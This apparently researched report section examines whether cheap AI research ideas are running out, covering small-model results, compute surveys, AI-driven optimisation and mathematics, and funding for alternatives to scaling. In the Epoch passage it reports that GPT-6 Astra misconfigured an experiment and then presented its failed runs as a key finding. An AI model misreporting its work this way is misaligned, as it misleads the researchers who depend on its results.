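The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), an earlier network that inspired TRM, shows why such results need independent tests. Its developers at Sapient Intelligence reported 41 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and credited a design modeled on the brain, with one part for slow planning and another for fast detail. ARC Prize, which runs the contest, retested HRM for *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32 percent on hidden puzzles, which is still impressive for its size. But an ordinary transformer of the same size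 scored within about five points of HRM when it replaced HRM in the training program. Most of the benefit came from repeatedly refining the answer and from training on the example grids of the test puzzles.

TRM makes better use of recursion than HRM. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that training through a full cycle of updates, instead of only the last two steps as in HRM, raised the Sudoku score from 57 to 87 percent. But both models share a serious limitation on ARC. They learn a separate code for each puzzle, so they can't attempt a new puzzle until someone has trained them on its examples.

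Attempts to extend the idea to text have gone less well. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* tests a version of TRM that produces its answer one character at a time. It finds no reliable gain over other designs given the same amount of computing, though some simpler two-step refinement methods did well. TRM has been more useful as part of larger systems. ARC Prize (2025) reports that the winner of that year's contest combined TRM-based parts with another model and scored 24 percent on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38 percent at $2.20 per puzzle.

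Researchers could have tried TRM years earlier, because ARC dates from 2019 and the Universal Transformer, which also refines its output in a loop, dates from 2018. TRM is the best example of a neglected cheap idea, but it is narrow and applies to a type of problem that offered developers little commercial reward.

### The strongest results of 2026

Sapient Intelligence applied its design to language in 2026. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a billion parameters for $1,472. On many tests, it did about as well as open models with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters that took 96 to 432 times as much computing to train.

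Much of the gain came from the training method. HRM-Text learned only by predicting the answers to questions, rather than by predicting ordinary text. It could also read all of a question at once, whereas a standard model reads each word using only the words before it. Wang and colleagues added these changes one at a time, using the same amount of computing each time. On grade-school math, a standard transformer scored 48 percent. The two changes to training raised this to 75 percent, and replacing the transformer with HRM raised it to 85 percent.

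The comparison with larger models overstates HRM-Text's advantage. Many of its training answers came from bigger models, and the 96- to 432-fold figures leave out the computing that went into those models. One of its main data sources, FLAN, also includes practice questions from several of the tests. In fairer tests, where the models used equal computing, HRM scored 82 percent on a reading test called DROP, compared with 77 percent for the best ordinary transformer. That gain is useful but far from hundredfold. TRM's training was unstable at a billion parameters in the same study, and HRM-Text has no results above that size.

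Magic, a company that develops coding models, reported the most important result in September. Its paper *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that Magic's training recipe matched DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about one-fiftieth of the computing. The run cost roughly $500,000. Magic then spent about $4 million on a run ten times as large, and the resulting model beat every open model Magic tested at predicting unseen code, research papers and mathematical reasoning. Training efficiency has historically tripled each year, so a 50-fold gain is about three and a half years of progress.

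This result is in the main line of AI research, and it held up over a tenfold increase in scale. But it was expensive to find. Magic had raised $465 million by August 2024 and had worked on the recipe since late that year. The company started with a few big bets, but most of the progress came from combining "tens of changes" to the model, the optimizer, the training objective and the data. If 30 equal changes produced the 50-fold gain, each one would have made training only 14 percent more efficient. Magic's staff saw these small gains accumulate over a long period, so the result was a sudden jump only to outsiders. Christiano had made an exception for private projects of this kind.

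Magic estimates that its recipe is 31 to 58 times as efficient as Kimi K2's on its main tests, but its advantage over the best closed models is probably smaller. It estimates that Meta's Muse Spark is 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which would make Magic's recipe about 9 to 18 times as efficient as Meta's. No comparable figures exist for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Magic also chose its data to suit programming and AI research at the expense of subjects such as local news, so some of the gain comes from specializing.

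*NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a smaller project by Q Labs, aimed instead to learn from less data. Participants could use unlimited computing but only 100 million tokens of text, and within a few weeks they matched a standard model trained on a billion. They trained several models and combined their predictions, a technique called ensembling that dates from the 1990s. Labs had little reason to try it while text was plentiful, because it multiplies the computing required. An old idea can therefore become an easy gain when a different resource runs short.

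### How much computing do useful ideas take?

A few famous cases can't show what is typical. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, looked more systematically at 36 pretraining improvements that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. This excludes ideas that attracted attention but that no leading developer adopted. For each improvement, he used the original paper to estimate how much computing the experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

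Nine of the 36 ideas took almost no computing to develop, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and needed no full training run. About half could have been developed with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2, an amount that costs around $4,000 today. About half could also have been developed on hardware no faster than eight H100s.

A small team could not always have done the work, even when it took few operations. Some of the nine were methods for spreading training over many chips, and testing one of them briefly required the speed of about 1,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip.

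More important for saturation, the later improvements on Barnett's list tended to use more computing. Of the 22 published from 2014 to 2022, 17 used no more than 2 × 10^21 operations, roughly GPT-2's training compute, compared with only four of the 14 published in 2023 and 2024. Barnett found that among improvements that used more than negligible computing, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, a typical improvement in this group will take 10^24 operations in 2028 and cost about $2 million.

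This could mean that researchers are running out of ideas that take little computing to develop, or that they use more computing because they have it, even when a smaller experiment would do. Nine of the 14 later improvements came from Meta's and DeepSeek's own teams, which routinely test ideas on large models. Developers also cite their own work more readily than other people's. Barnett's figures measure how much computing researchers used, which may be much more than they needed.

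His list also doesn't measure gains, so it reveals little about how much an idea was worth. It counts only the first paper on each idea, and proving that the idea works in a large model can cost far more. Magic found that many tricks from the NanoGPT speedrun did nothing for big models. Small tests can also understate an idea's value, as with chain-of-thought, or with the transformer, whose lead over the LSTM grew with scale in Gundlach's experiments. A team with a small budget will therefore drop some useful ideas and spend time on others that don't matter.

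### Why the record is misleading

People remember successes more than failures. Jolicoeur-Martineau is unusual in listing five ideas that did not work. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that reports of AI's contributions to research, including to the NanoGPT speedrun, are biased toward successes, and reports of human discoveries surely are too. The ARC contest gives some idea of the odds of success because it also records the losing teams' results. In 2025, 1,455 teams entered, and the fifth-best scored only 6.5 percent.

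The number of failures matters because researchers' time is expensive. At Anthropic's average pay, testing an idea costs about $112,000 if it takes one person a month and $5,000 of computing. A method that saved 1 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2025 would have been worth about $80 million. So the search would have paid for itself if more than about one idea in 700 saved that much. Nobody outside the labs knows whether the true rate is higher or lower.

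A cheap demonstration can also depend on earlier models that were expensive to build, as s1 and HRM-Text did. The best-known example of a misleadingly low price is DeepSeek's V3, whose widely quoted cost of under $6 million covered only the final training run. These earlier costs matter less once an expensive model is available, because the next researcher pays only the additional cost, which was very low for s1. Each generation of models therefore creates new easy gains, though those from distillation mostly help developers catch up.

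Finally, a lab may have known about an idea long before someone else published it. OpenAI had working reasoning models before the s1 team began. In July 2026, *OpenAI engineers claim to discover way to cut inference costs in half* (Hess, 2026) reported a large saving in the cost of running OpenAI's models. If half of the company's planned $50 billion computing budget for 2026 goes to serving customers, such a method could save more than $12 billion a year, and the company has little reason to share it. Barnett's list includes no closed models, so it also misses ideas that labs keep secret. Secrecy makes published ideas look newer than they are, which exaggerates how much the leading labs missed. It also keeps some cheap discoveries from ever becoming public.

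### Does this look like saturation?

| Idea | Computing cost | First reported gain | Feasible for | In large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought (2022) | No training needed | 18 to 57 percent on school math | 1.5 years | Gain grew |
| FlashAttention (2022) | About $1,400 | Up to 3-fold faster training | 5 years | Works equally well |
| DPO (2023) | Probably thousands of dollars | Simpler training, similar quality | 4 years | Works, but no large gain |
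| Muon (2024) | About $8 per trial | 1.35-fold faster training | 6 years | About 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters |
| s1 (2025) | $14 for the training run | 27 to 57 percent on competition math | A few months | Copies part of what larger models can do |
| TRM (2025) | About $600 for the ARC run | 87 percent on Sudoku where R1 scored zero | 6 years | Unstable at 1 billion parameters |
| HRM-Text (2026) | $1,472 for the training run | 5 points on DROP over a transformer | About a year | Untested above 1 billion parameters |
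| Magic's recipe (2026) | $500,000 for the matching run, far more for the search | 50-fold less computing | Unknown | Held in a $4 million run |

The record for the main line of work fits a mild form of saturation. The only two cheap ideas here with large, proven effects on leading models date from 2022, even though the search has grown enormously since then. The later ideas have small effects at scale, apply narrowly, or are ways of catching up. Magic's result shows that large gains remain in the main line, but the company seems to have reached them through years of steady, expensive work, as Christiano would expect.

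This conclusion is tentative because eight hand-picked cases can't establish a rate of discovery, and the value of an idea may take years to become clear. In early 2022, for example, few people would have guessed that chain-of-thought would lead to a new kind of model.

The evidence from less crowded areas points more toward misallocation. TRM and the Slowrun ensembles were old ideas that gave large gains as soon as somebody applied them to problems the big labs had little reason to work on. Whether such ideas matter for general AI is mostly untested, though a test would be cheap. Training costs rise with model size and the amount of data, so an HRM-Text with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would cost about $150,000. If no lab has tried this, the focus on scaling may be leaving at least one cheap experiment undone. If a lab has tried it and failed without reporting it, the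 field has been searched more thoroughly than it appears.

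## What have AI systems found that human researchers missed?

AI systems now search for improvements to AI, and their findings are evidence of how much human researchers missed. They have found gains of a few percent in the code that specialists had worked on hardest, and larger gains in some less studied code. They have also solved famous mathematics problems that people had failed to solve for decades. But no publicly reported discovery by an AI system has changed AI research as much as the transformer did.

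### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that improves computer programs by trial and error. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and gives it a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

1. It selects some of the best programs so far and puts them in a prompt.
2. Language models from Google's Gemini family rewrite parts of those programs. A fast model produces many variations, and a stronger model adds better-informed suggestions.
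3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. The programs and their scores go into a database, from which AlphaEvolve makes its next selection.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, mostly used a version of AlphaEvolve in which each program is a search method. The program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best answer it can, and its score is the quality of that answer. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a search that uses little compute to go through millions of possibilities. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of calls to a language model, compared with millions for FunSearch, an earlier system.

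One of AlphaEvolve's first discoveries was a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine can run out of memory while its processor still has spare capacity, and the new rule puts such idle resources to use, according to VentureBeat. It recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing worldwide. Saving 0.7 percent of the $51 billion that Alphabet spent on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 would be worth about $360 million.

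AlphaEvolve also made one of Gemini's matrix multiplication programs 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. The time saved is worth a lot of money to Google, but it is a small advance in methods, because training efficiency has historically improved by 1 percent about every three days.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. It also doubled the training speed of one of the largest transformer models at the payments company Klarna. This was a far larger speedup than it achieved on Gemini, probably because fewer specialists had worked on Klarna's model.

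### Karpathy's automated experiments

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, let an AI agent experiment on a small language model that he had already tuned by hand. The agent could change the training program and then train the model for up to five minutes. If the model became better at predicting text it had not seen, the agent kept the change and built on it. Otherwise it went back to the previous version.

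Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still small model. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the changes cut the model's training time by 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. At $2 an hour for one GPU, the 700 experiments cost at most $117, plus the cost of running the agent.

Karpathy was surprised that the agent found so much in a project he considered well tuned. The changes saved only about 0.6 percent each on average, and 34 of every 35 experiments produced nothing useful. An expert could have found any one of these changes but had little reason to spend an afternoon on it. If the full 11 percent carried over to frontier models, it would equal five or six weeks of normal progress in training efficiency. Much of it might not carry over, just as many tricks from the NanoGPT speedrun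 did not.

AI agents have not yet overtaken people on the NanoGPT speedrun, where many contestants have worked on the same small problem. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a version of the contest about optimizers. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, closed 82 percent of the gap between the starting program and the human record in nearly nine days, with about half of that improvement in the first 24 hours. The comparison leaves out newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, so it may understate what agents can do now.

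### Gains in heavily optimized code

Kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip, are a good place to check whether the easy gains are gone, because their speed is easy to measure and experts have worked on some far more than others. The attention kernel is among the most heavily optimized in AI. Specialists spent months adapting it to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave this kernel to a coding agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent decided for itself what to look at and when to test its code, whereas in AlphaEvolve a fixed procedure makes those decisions. It could read chip manuals, look for the cause of a slowdown and return to earlier versions of its code. It worked for seven days without human help, explored more than 500 ideas and produced 40 successive versions.

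The final version was up to 3.5 percent faster than Nvidia's kernel and up to 10.5 percent faster than FlashAttention-4, the best open-source one. Its advantage on shorter texts was too small to distinguish from measurement noise for attention that covers a whole text at once. The agent then spent 30 minutes adapting its kernel to a common variant of attention, and the result was up to 7 percent faster than Nvidia's kernel for that variant. Chen and colleagues also tried the system on GatedDeltaNet, a newer alternative to standard attention, and its version ran up to 4.1 times as fast as an existing open-source one.

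| Target | Earlier work by people | Gain from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Standard text-generation attention on Blackwell chips | Months of work by specialists | 0.4 to 3.5 percent over Nvidia's kernel |
| Karpathy's small language model | Tuning by one expert | 11 percent less training time |
| Gemini's matrix multiplication | Expert work, typically for weeks at a time | 23 percent faster |
| Low-level instructions for FlashAttention | Little, because engineers usually leave this to automatic tools | Up to 32.5 percent faster |
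| GatedDeltaNet | Expert-tuned, but probably less heavily | Up to 4.1 times as fast |

The pattern fits the idea that people had already found most of the easy gains where they had looked hardest. This evidence is only suggestive, because the systems and baselines differ and several figures are best cases. In *KernelEvolve* (2025), Meta reported gains of 1.5 to 2 times on kernels for its own products and said development time fell from weeks to hours. A company with many kernels can't give each one months of expert attention, so automated search can find improvements even if the company's engineers are excellent.

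### How well can models do research?

Optimizing a program toward a known score is only part of research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation by METR, found that public models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization tasks. Newer models also help people more. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The pilot used a single task and didn't compare either group with people working without AI.

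Models do worse when a task has no clear score. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's results are mixed too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents independently completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models).

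Epoch AI tested models on work that its own employees do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from an earlier round of the same project. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

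These weaknesses make AI's modest discoveries weak evidence of saturation. A system that starts from existing ideas and stops at its first attempt will search thoroughly around methods people already use but rarely look elsewhere, so it could miss another advance as important as the transformer.

AI systems may still be speeding up research considerably. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's conclusions from internal data at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about 2 times as fast (range 1.3 to 3) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no strong diminishing returns.

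If so, Anthropic's part of the field is not close to exhausted. But outsiders can't check this well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public findings also don't separate new ideas from faster programming and testing of ideas people already had.

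### Mathematics as a comparison

AI's results in mathematics have been much more dramatic. In December 2026, djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, published *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

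The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math* covers OpenAI's October release of 722 AI-written papers. According to Retraction Watch, the papers solved or made progress on 372 problems. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. That is a rough success rate of 9 percent, counting partial progress. A mathematician spending a few hours on each problem would not be expected to do as well.

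A weak search method can make a field seem to have fewer gains left than it does. In 2025, Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in 20 percent, which could have suggested that mathematicians had left only modest gains. The 2026 results came from a different kind of test, since AlphaEvolve mostly looked for better examples and numerical bounds, while the 2026 models also wrote long proofs.

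Mathematics is an imperfect guide to AI research, partly because it was never heavily funded. A proof of a famous conjecture rarely earns much money, so companies had little reason to hire thousands of people to look for one. Many gifted mathematicians tried the best-known problems, but there were far fewer of them than a trillion-dollar industry can hire.

Checking is also much easier in mathematics. A computer can verify a formal proof with little compute, which gives a model a clear signal to learn from. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration in AI's abilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Testing an idea for training language models, by contrast, may take a run costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. Mathematicians had also already written down their open problems, whereas nobody has a list of the 100 most important missing ideas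 in AI. Someone has to think of the question first, and METR and Epoch AI found that models do this kind of work badly.

### Easy for whom?

A gain is easy only relative to the costs of whoever is searching for it. Suppose that every attempt at an improvement has the same chance of success. Then

cost per improvement = (cost of preparing an attempt + cost of testing it) ÷ chance of success

In Karpathy's experiments, 1 attempt in 35 succeeded and a five-minute test cost about $0.17. A researcher who costs $500 an hour and spends half an hour preparing each attempt would add $250 to its cost. Suppose an AI agent adds $1 instead and is just as likely to succeed.

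| | Researcher | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing one attempt | $250 | $1 |
| Cost per improvement with a $0.17 test | about $8,800 | about $41 |
| Cost per improvement with a $100,000 test | $3.51 million | $3.50 million |

With a $1 test, an agent can profitably look for a $1,000 improvement that wouldn't be worth a researcher's time. Machines can therefore find worthwhile gains in a field even after competent researchers have exhausted the ones worth their own time. The $1 is only an assumption, but machine search can be very cheap. Georgiev and colleagues spent a few dollars on a language model to beat the best published result on one fairly simple mathematical problem, although the cheap model they used could not find the best answers to a harder one.

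Total spending on machine search can still be large. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' coding agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day, more than six times the average daily cost of an Anthropic employee. That spending makes sense only if the agents do far more work than one person could, or much more valuable work.

If searching quickly becomes much cheaper, many gains could come within reach at about the same time. This complicates Christiano's argument, because past spending does not show what a cheaper or more capable searcher will find. In mathematics, models had been improving for years when the number of famous problems solved rose from at most four a year to 32 in six months. This counts against a reply Christiano could make, that gains should arrive gradually because AI systems improve gradually.

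The same burst is less likely in AI research that needs large experiments. When each test costs $100,000, replacing the researcher with an agent that costs almost nothing lowers the cost of an improvement by only about a quarter of a percent. Agents could still lower it much further by finding cheaper tests or choosing experiments that are more likely to work. Doubling the chance of success would halve the cost, but that requires judging which ideas deserve a test, and models are not yet as good at that as they are at optimization.

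## Who funds approaches other than scaling language models?

Venture capital firms and chipmakers provide most of the money for other approaches, and governments add a little. By December 2026, ten companies with a declared plan to do something other than scale language models had raised about $6 billion. The total rises to about $18 billion if it includes Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the richest and most secretive company that might belong in the group. Both sums are tiny compared with capex but enormous compared with the cost of earlier AI breakthroughs.

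### What counts as another approach

A standard language model is a transformer that learns mainly by predicting human-written text. It needs a huge amount of that text and runs on digital chips such as GPUs. A company counts here as pursuing another approach if its main research plan is to replace one of these features.

| Group | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Different learning methods | What the system learns from, or the kind of network or program that learns | AMI Labs, World Labs, Ineffable Intelligence, Ndea, Sakana AI, Liquid AI |
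| Data-efficient training | How much data the system needs | Flapping Airplanes |
| Different hardware | The chips that do the computing | Unconventional AI |

The learning methods have little in common except that they differ from text prediction:

- A world model predicts how a scene will change, often in response to an action.
- In reinforcement learning from experience, a system acts, receives rewards and improves without human examples, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go.
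- Program synthesis searches for a short program that reproduces some examples, then runs that program on new cases.
- An energy-based model scores how badly a proposed answer fits a question, and the system searches for an answer with a low score.
- Brain-inspired designs borrow from the structure of nervous systems.

World models have attracted the most investment of these approaches. Fortune traces many current efforts to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who trained a network to predict what happens next in simple video games. They then trained a small controller inside the network's predictions, and in one case the controller could play the real game without having practiced on it.

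Developers now build world models in at least two ways. Some generate the scene itself. World Labs, for example, turns a picture or a description into a three-dimensional scene made of millions of tiny particles, a technique that VentureBeat calls Gaussian splats. Others use a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts only a summary of the scene. In simplified form, training reduces the quantity

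error = ‖P(E(now), action) − E(next)‖²

where E is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and P predicts the next list from the current one and an action. A JEPA can therefore ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. But if E gave every image the same list, the error would be zero and the model would have learned nothing, so designers have to add a rule that keeps the lists different.

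Many of these companies still rely on scaling, training large neural networks with a lot of computing power. Nvidia, for example, trained its Cosmos world models on 20 million hours of video rather than on text, according to Emergent's *World Models AI*.

Several well-funded companies are also hard to classify. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that the new lab was negotiating in September to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, but it is unclear whether the lab is pursuing a new approach. *From Words to Worlds* (Shimel, 2026) includes the driverless-car companies Waymo, Waabi and Wayve among the developers of world models, although most of their money pays for getting cars on the road. The total of $6 billion excludes all four companies.

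### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's designers and a co-founder of OpenAI, started SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said they planned to build a safe superintelligence without selling other products first. Gross left for Meta in 2025.

Safe Superintelligence had raised more than $7 billion by July 2026 and was valued at $32 billion, according to PitchBook data in SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, lists rounds of $1 billion in September 2024 and a reported $2 billion in March 2025, which leaves about $4 billion unexplained.

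Nvidia then invested in SSI in July 2026. The companies did not disclose the amount, but press reports put it at $5 billion. SSI said in the joint announcement that the deal would let it increase its computing tenfold, and Sutskever said the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up" (Nvidia, 2026). SSI expects the increase to take no more than 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026).

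Nobody outside SSI and its investors knows whether the company is pursuing an approach other than scaling language models. The announcement mentions "a new research direction" but doesn't describe it. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that the first product might be near and might be a language model. SSI has more funding than the ten others combined, so any estimate of the money behind other approaches depends mostly on whether it includes SSI.

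### World-model companies

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), announced a $1.03 billion funding round in March 2026. The company was less than three months old, and investors valued it at $3.5 billion before the new investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

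AMI Labs wants to build systems that understand the world, remember, reason and plan. It will train them mainly on visual data, according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. The company's *Official launch* (2026) names five lead investors: Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions, which invests Jeff Bezos's money. Nvidia, Toyota Ventures and the Singapore state investor Temasek also invested. Sacra's *AMI Labs* also lists a unit of Bpifrance, the French public investment bank.

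Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, founded World Labs in 2024. It raised $230 million that year and another $1 billion in February 2026, including $200 million from the design software company Autodesk, which wants to use world models in its tools. World Labs researches how objects are arranged in three-dimensional space and how they interact.

Smaller companies have since raised money too. Odyssey ML raised €267 million (about $310 million) in June from investors including Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). In November, Faisal (2026) reported in *Ex-DeepMind Duo's Robot-Brain Startup Embo Raises $110 Million Seed* that Andreessen Horowitz had led a round for Embo, founded by two former DeepMind researchers. Embo first trains its model to predict internet video, which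 it hopes will give robots a broader knowledge of physics than demonstrations could. Aether AI, founded by Biwei Huang of the University of California, San Diego, has raised only $20 million. It wants robots to learn causes and effects, an approach that Dina (2026), in *Aether AI raises $20mn to build causal world models*, calls a direct challenge to the reliance on scaling.

At least one more large funding round may be coming. Emulate, founded by former members of DeepMind's Genie world-model team, was in talks in September to raise up to $700 million, according to Dina (2026), *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*.

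### Companies with other plans

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to build systems that learn from their own experience. The company raised about $1 billion in the first half of 2026 in a round led by the venture firm Sequoia. Silver plans to extend AlphaGo Zero's method from Go, where a program always knows the rules and who won, to problems where these are much less clear.

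Flapping Airplanes wants to train AI with less data and computing. It raised its first $180 million in January 2026. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it raised $1 billion in October at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its January valuation. Index and Lux led the round. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes a lab with the same figures, and says it has no product and raised $1 billion over nine months. If that includes the January money, the company has raised $1 billion in total rather than $1.18 billion.

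François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, and Mike Knoop started Ndea in January 2025 to combine deep learning with program synthesis. They gave no funding figure at the launch. Sakana AI in Tokyo, which takes ideas from evolution and collective behavior in nature, had raised about $380 million by the end of 2025. Liquid AI, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with networks modeled on a roundworm's nervous system, had raised about $300 million by the end of 2024, most of it in a round led by AMD.

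Unconventional AI, a hardware company founded by Naveen Rao, raised $475 million in December 2025 from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed. Digital chips represent every number with switches that are either on or off. Rao wants to build chips that use the physical behavior of their circuits to do arithmetic directly, which could take far less energy.

| Company | Main idea | Documented funding |
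|---|---|---|
| World Labs | World models of 3D space | $1,230 million |
| Flapping Airplanes | Less data and computing | $1,180 million |
| AMI Labs | JEPA world models | $1,030 million |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Learning from experience | about $1,000 million |
| Unconventional AI | Energy-efficient hardware | $475 million |
| Sakana AI | Evolution and collective behavior | about $380 million |
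| Odyssey ML | World models | about $310 million |
| Liquid AI | Brain-inspired networks | about $300 million |
| Embo | World models for robots | $110 million |
| Aether AI | Causal world models | $20 million |
| Total | | about $6,035 million |

### The investors' own interests

The same few investors recur, most often Nvidia. Besides SSI, AMI Labs, Odyssey and Embo, it has backed Sakana and Noeri, a company led by two Stanford professors. Noeri works on self-improving AI and raised $110 million in November, according to *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026).

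Nvidia benefits from the success of any approach that needs a lot of GPUs, and it gets some of its investment back when the startups it funds buy its chips. SSI's expansion, for instance, will use Nvidia's newest systems. So Nvidia has a good reason to fund alternatives to language models, but less reason to fund alternatives to GPUs or methods that need far less computing.

Big technology companies can also treat these investments as insurance. Alphabet has invested in SSI and Amazon in Odyssey, although both spend far more on conventional AI. A few hundred million dollars is a small price for them to learn early about a method that could make their main investment obsolete.

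Small, unusual projects have fewer sources of funding. LeCun and Oriol Vinyals, a co-lead of Google's Gemini models, joined 224 Ventures, a fund that invests $1 million to $5 million at a time in young AI companies. Its $100 million would pay for 20 to 100 such investments. Stanciuc (2026), in *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M*, reports that most of the fund's investors are AI insiders, who may be better than most at judging an unproven idea. But the fund backs AI companies in general, so only some of the money will go to other approaches. Kindred Ventures also invests in small world-model companies, according to Fortune. It has backed Overworld, a Rhode Island developer of interactive game worlds, and Causal Labs, which works on weather prediction. Both companies have an obvious use for their technology, but a new theory of learning might not have one for years.

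### Public money and university computing

Governments can fund research that no investor would expect to profit from, but their programs for new approaches are small and usually mix basic research with other goals.

One of the most relevant programs is Scaling Compute, run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It has £42 million to look for ways to cut the cost of AI computing a thousandfold, partly through new kinds of hardware. The startup Unconventional AI raised several times that amount in a single funding round.

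In the United States, the defense research agency DARPA announced in 2018 that it would spend more than $2 billion over several years on new and existing AI programs. It wanted machines that could adapt to new situations and reason about context, and it has since funded work that combines neural networks with symbolic logic. In July 2025, the National Science Foundation and its partners announced $100 million for five AI research institutes and a shared hub. Some study the foundations of machine learning, while others apply AI to subjects such as chemistry and materials.

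The European Union's largest investment in brain-inspired research was the Human Brain Project, which cost €607 million over ten years and ended in 2023. Most of the money went to neuroscience, databases and simulation, although the project also helped build two computers that imitate networks of neurons. It produced no leading AI model, but this is only weak evidence against brain-inspired AI because the project mainly aimed to understand the brain.

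Access to computing matters to universities as much as grants do. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions, and two-thirds of them rated their access to computing at three out of five or lower. The paper also found that a university group could reproduce a billion-parameter language model on 4 GPUs in 18 days. The original developers had used 64 GPUs for three days, so the reproduction took about a third of the GPU time. An academic group can therefore test a new method at that size, but it can't run many such tests or train much larger models.

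Governments have begun to build shared computers for researchers. The NSF started a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024 to give American researchers access to computing power and data. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. OpenAI had more than 300 times as much computing power at the end of that year. Isambard-AI could still test an unusual idea well beyond the scale of a university laboratory if its managers gave one project a large part of the machine.

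### How large is the share?

Funding for other approaches can be roughly compared with two totals. Investors gave two leading labs about $263 billion, made up of Anthropic's $141.1 billion up to June 2026 and OpenAI's $122 billion round in March. Hyperscaler capex from 2023 to 2026 comes to $1,588 billion in Vanguard's figures.

| What the total includes | Amount | Relative to lab funding | Relative to capex |
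|---|---|---|---|
| The ten companies | $6.0 billion | 2.3% | 0.4% |
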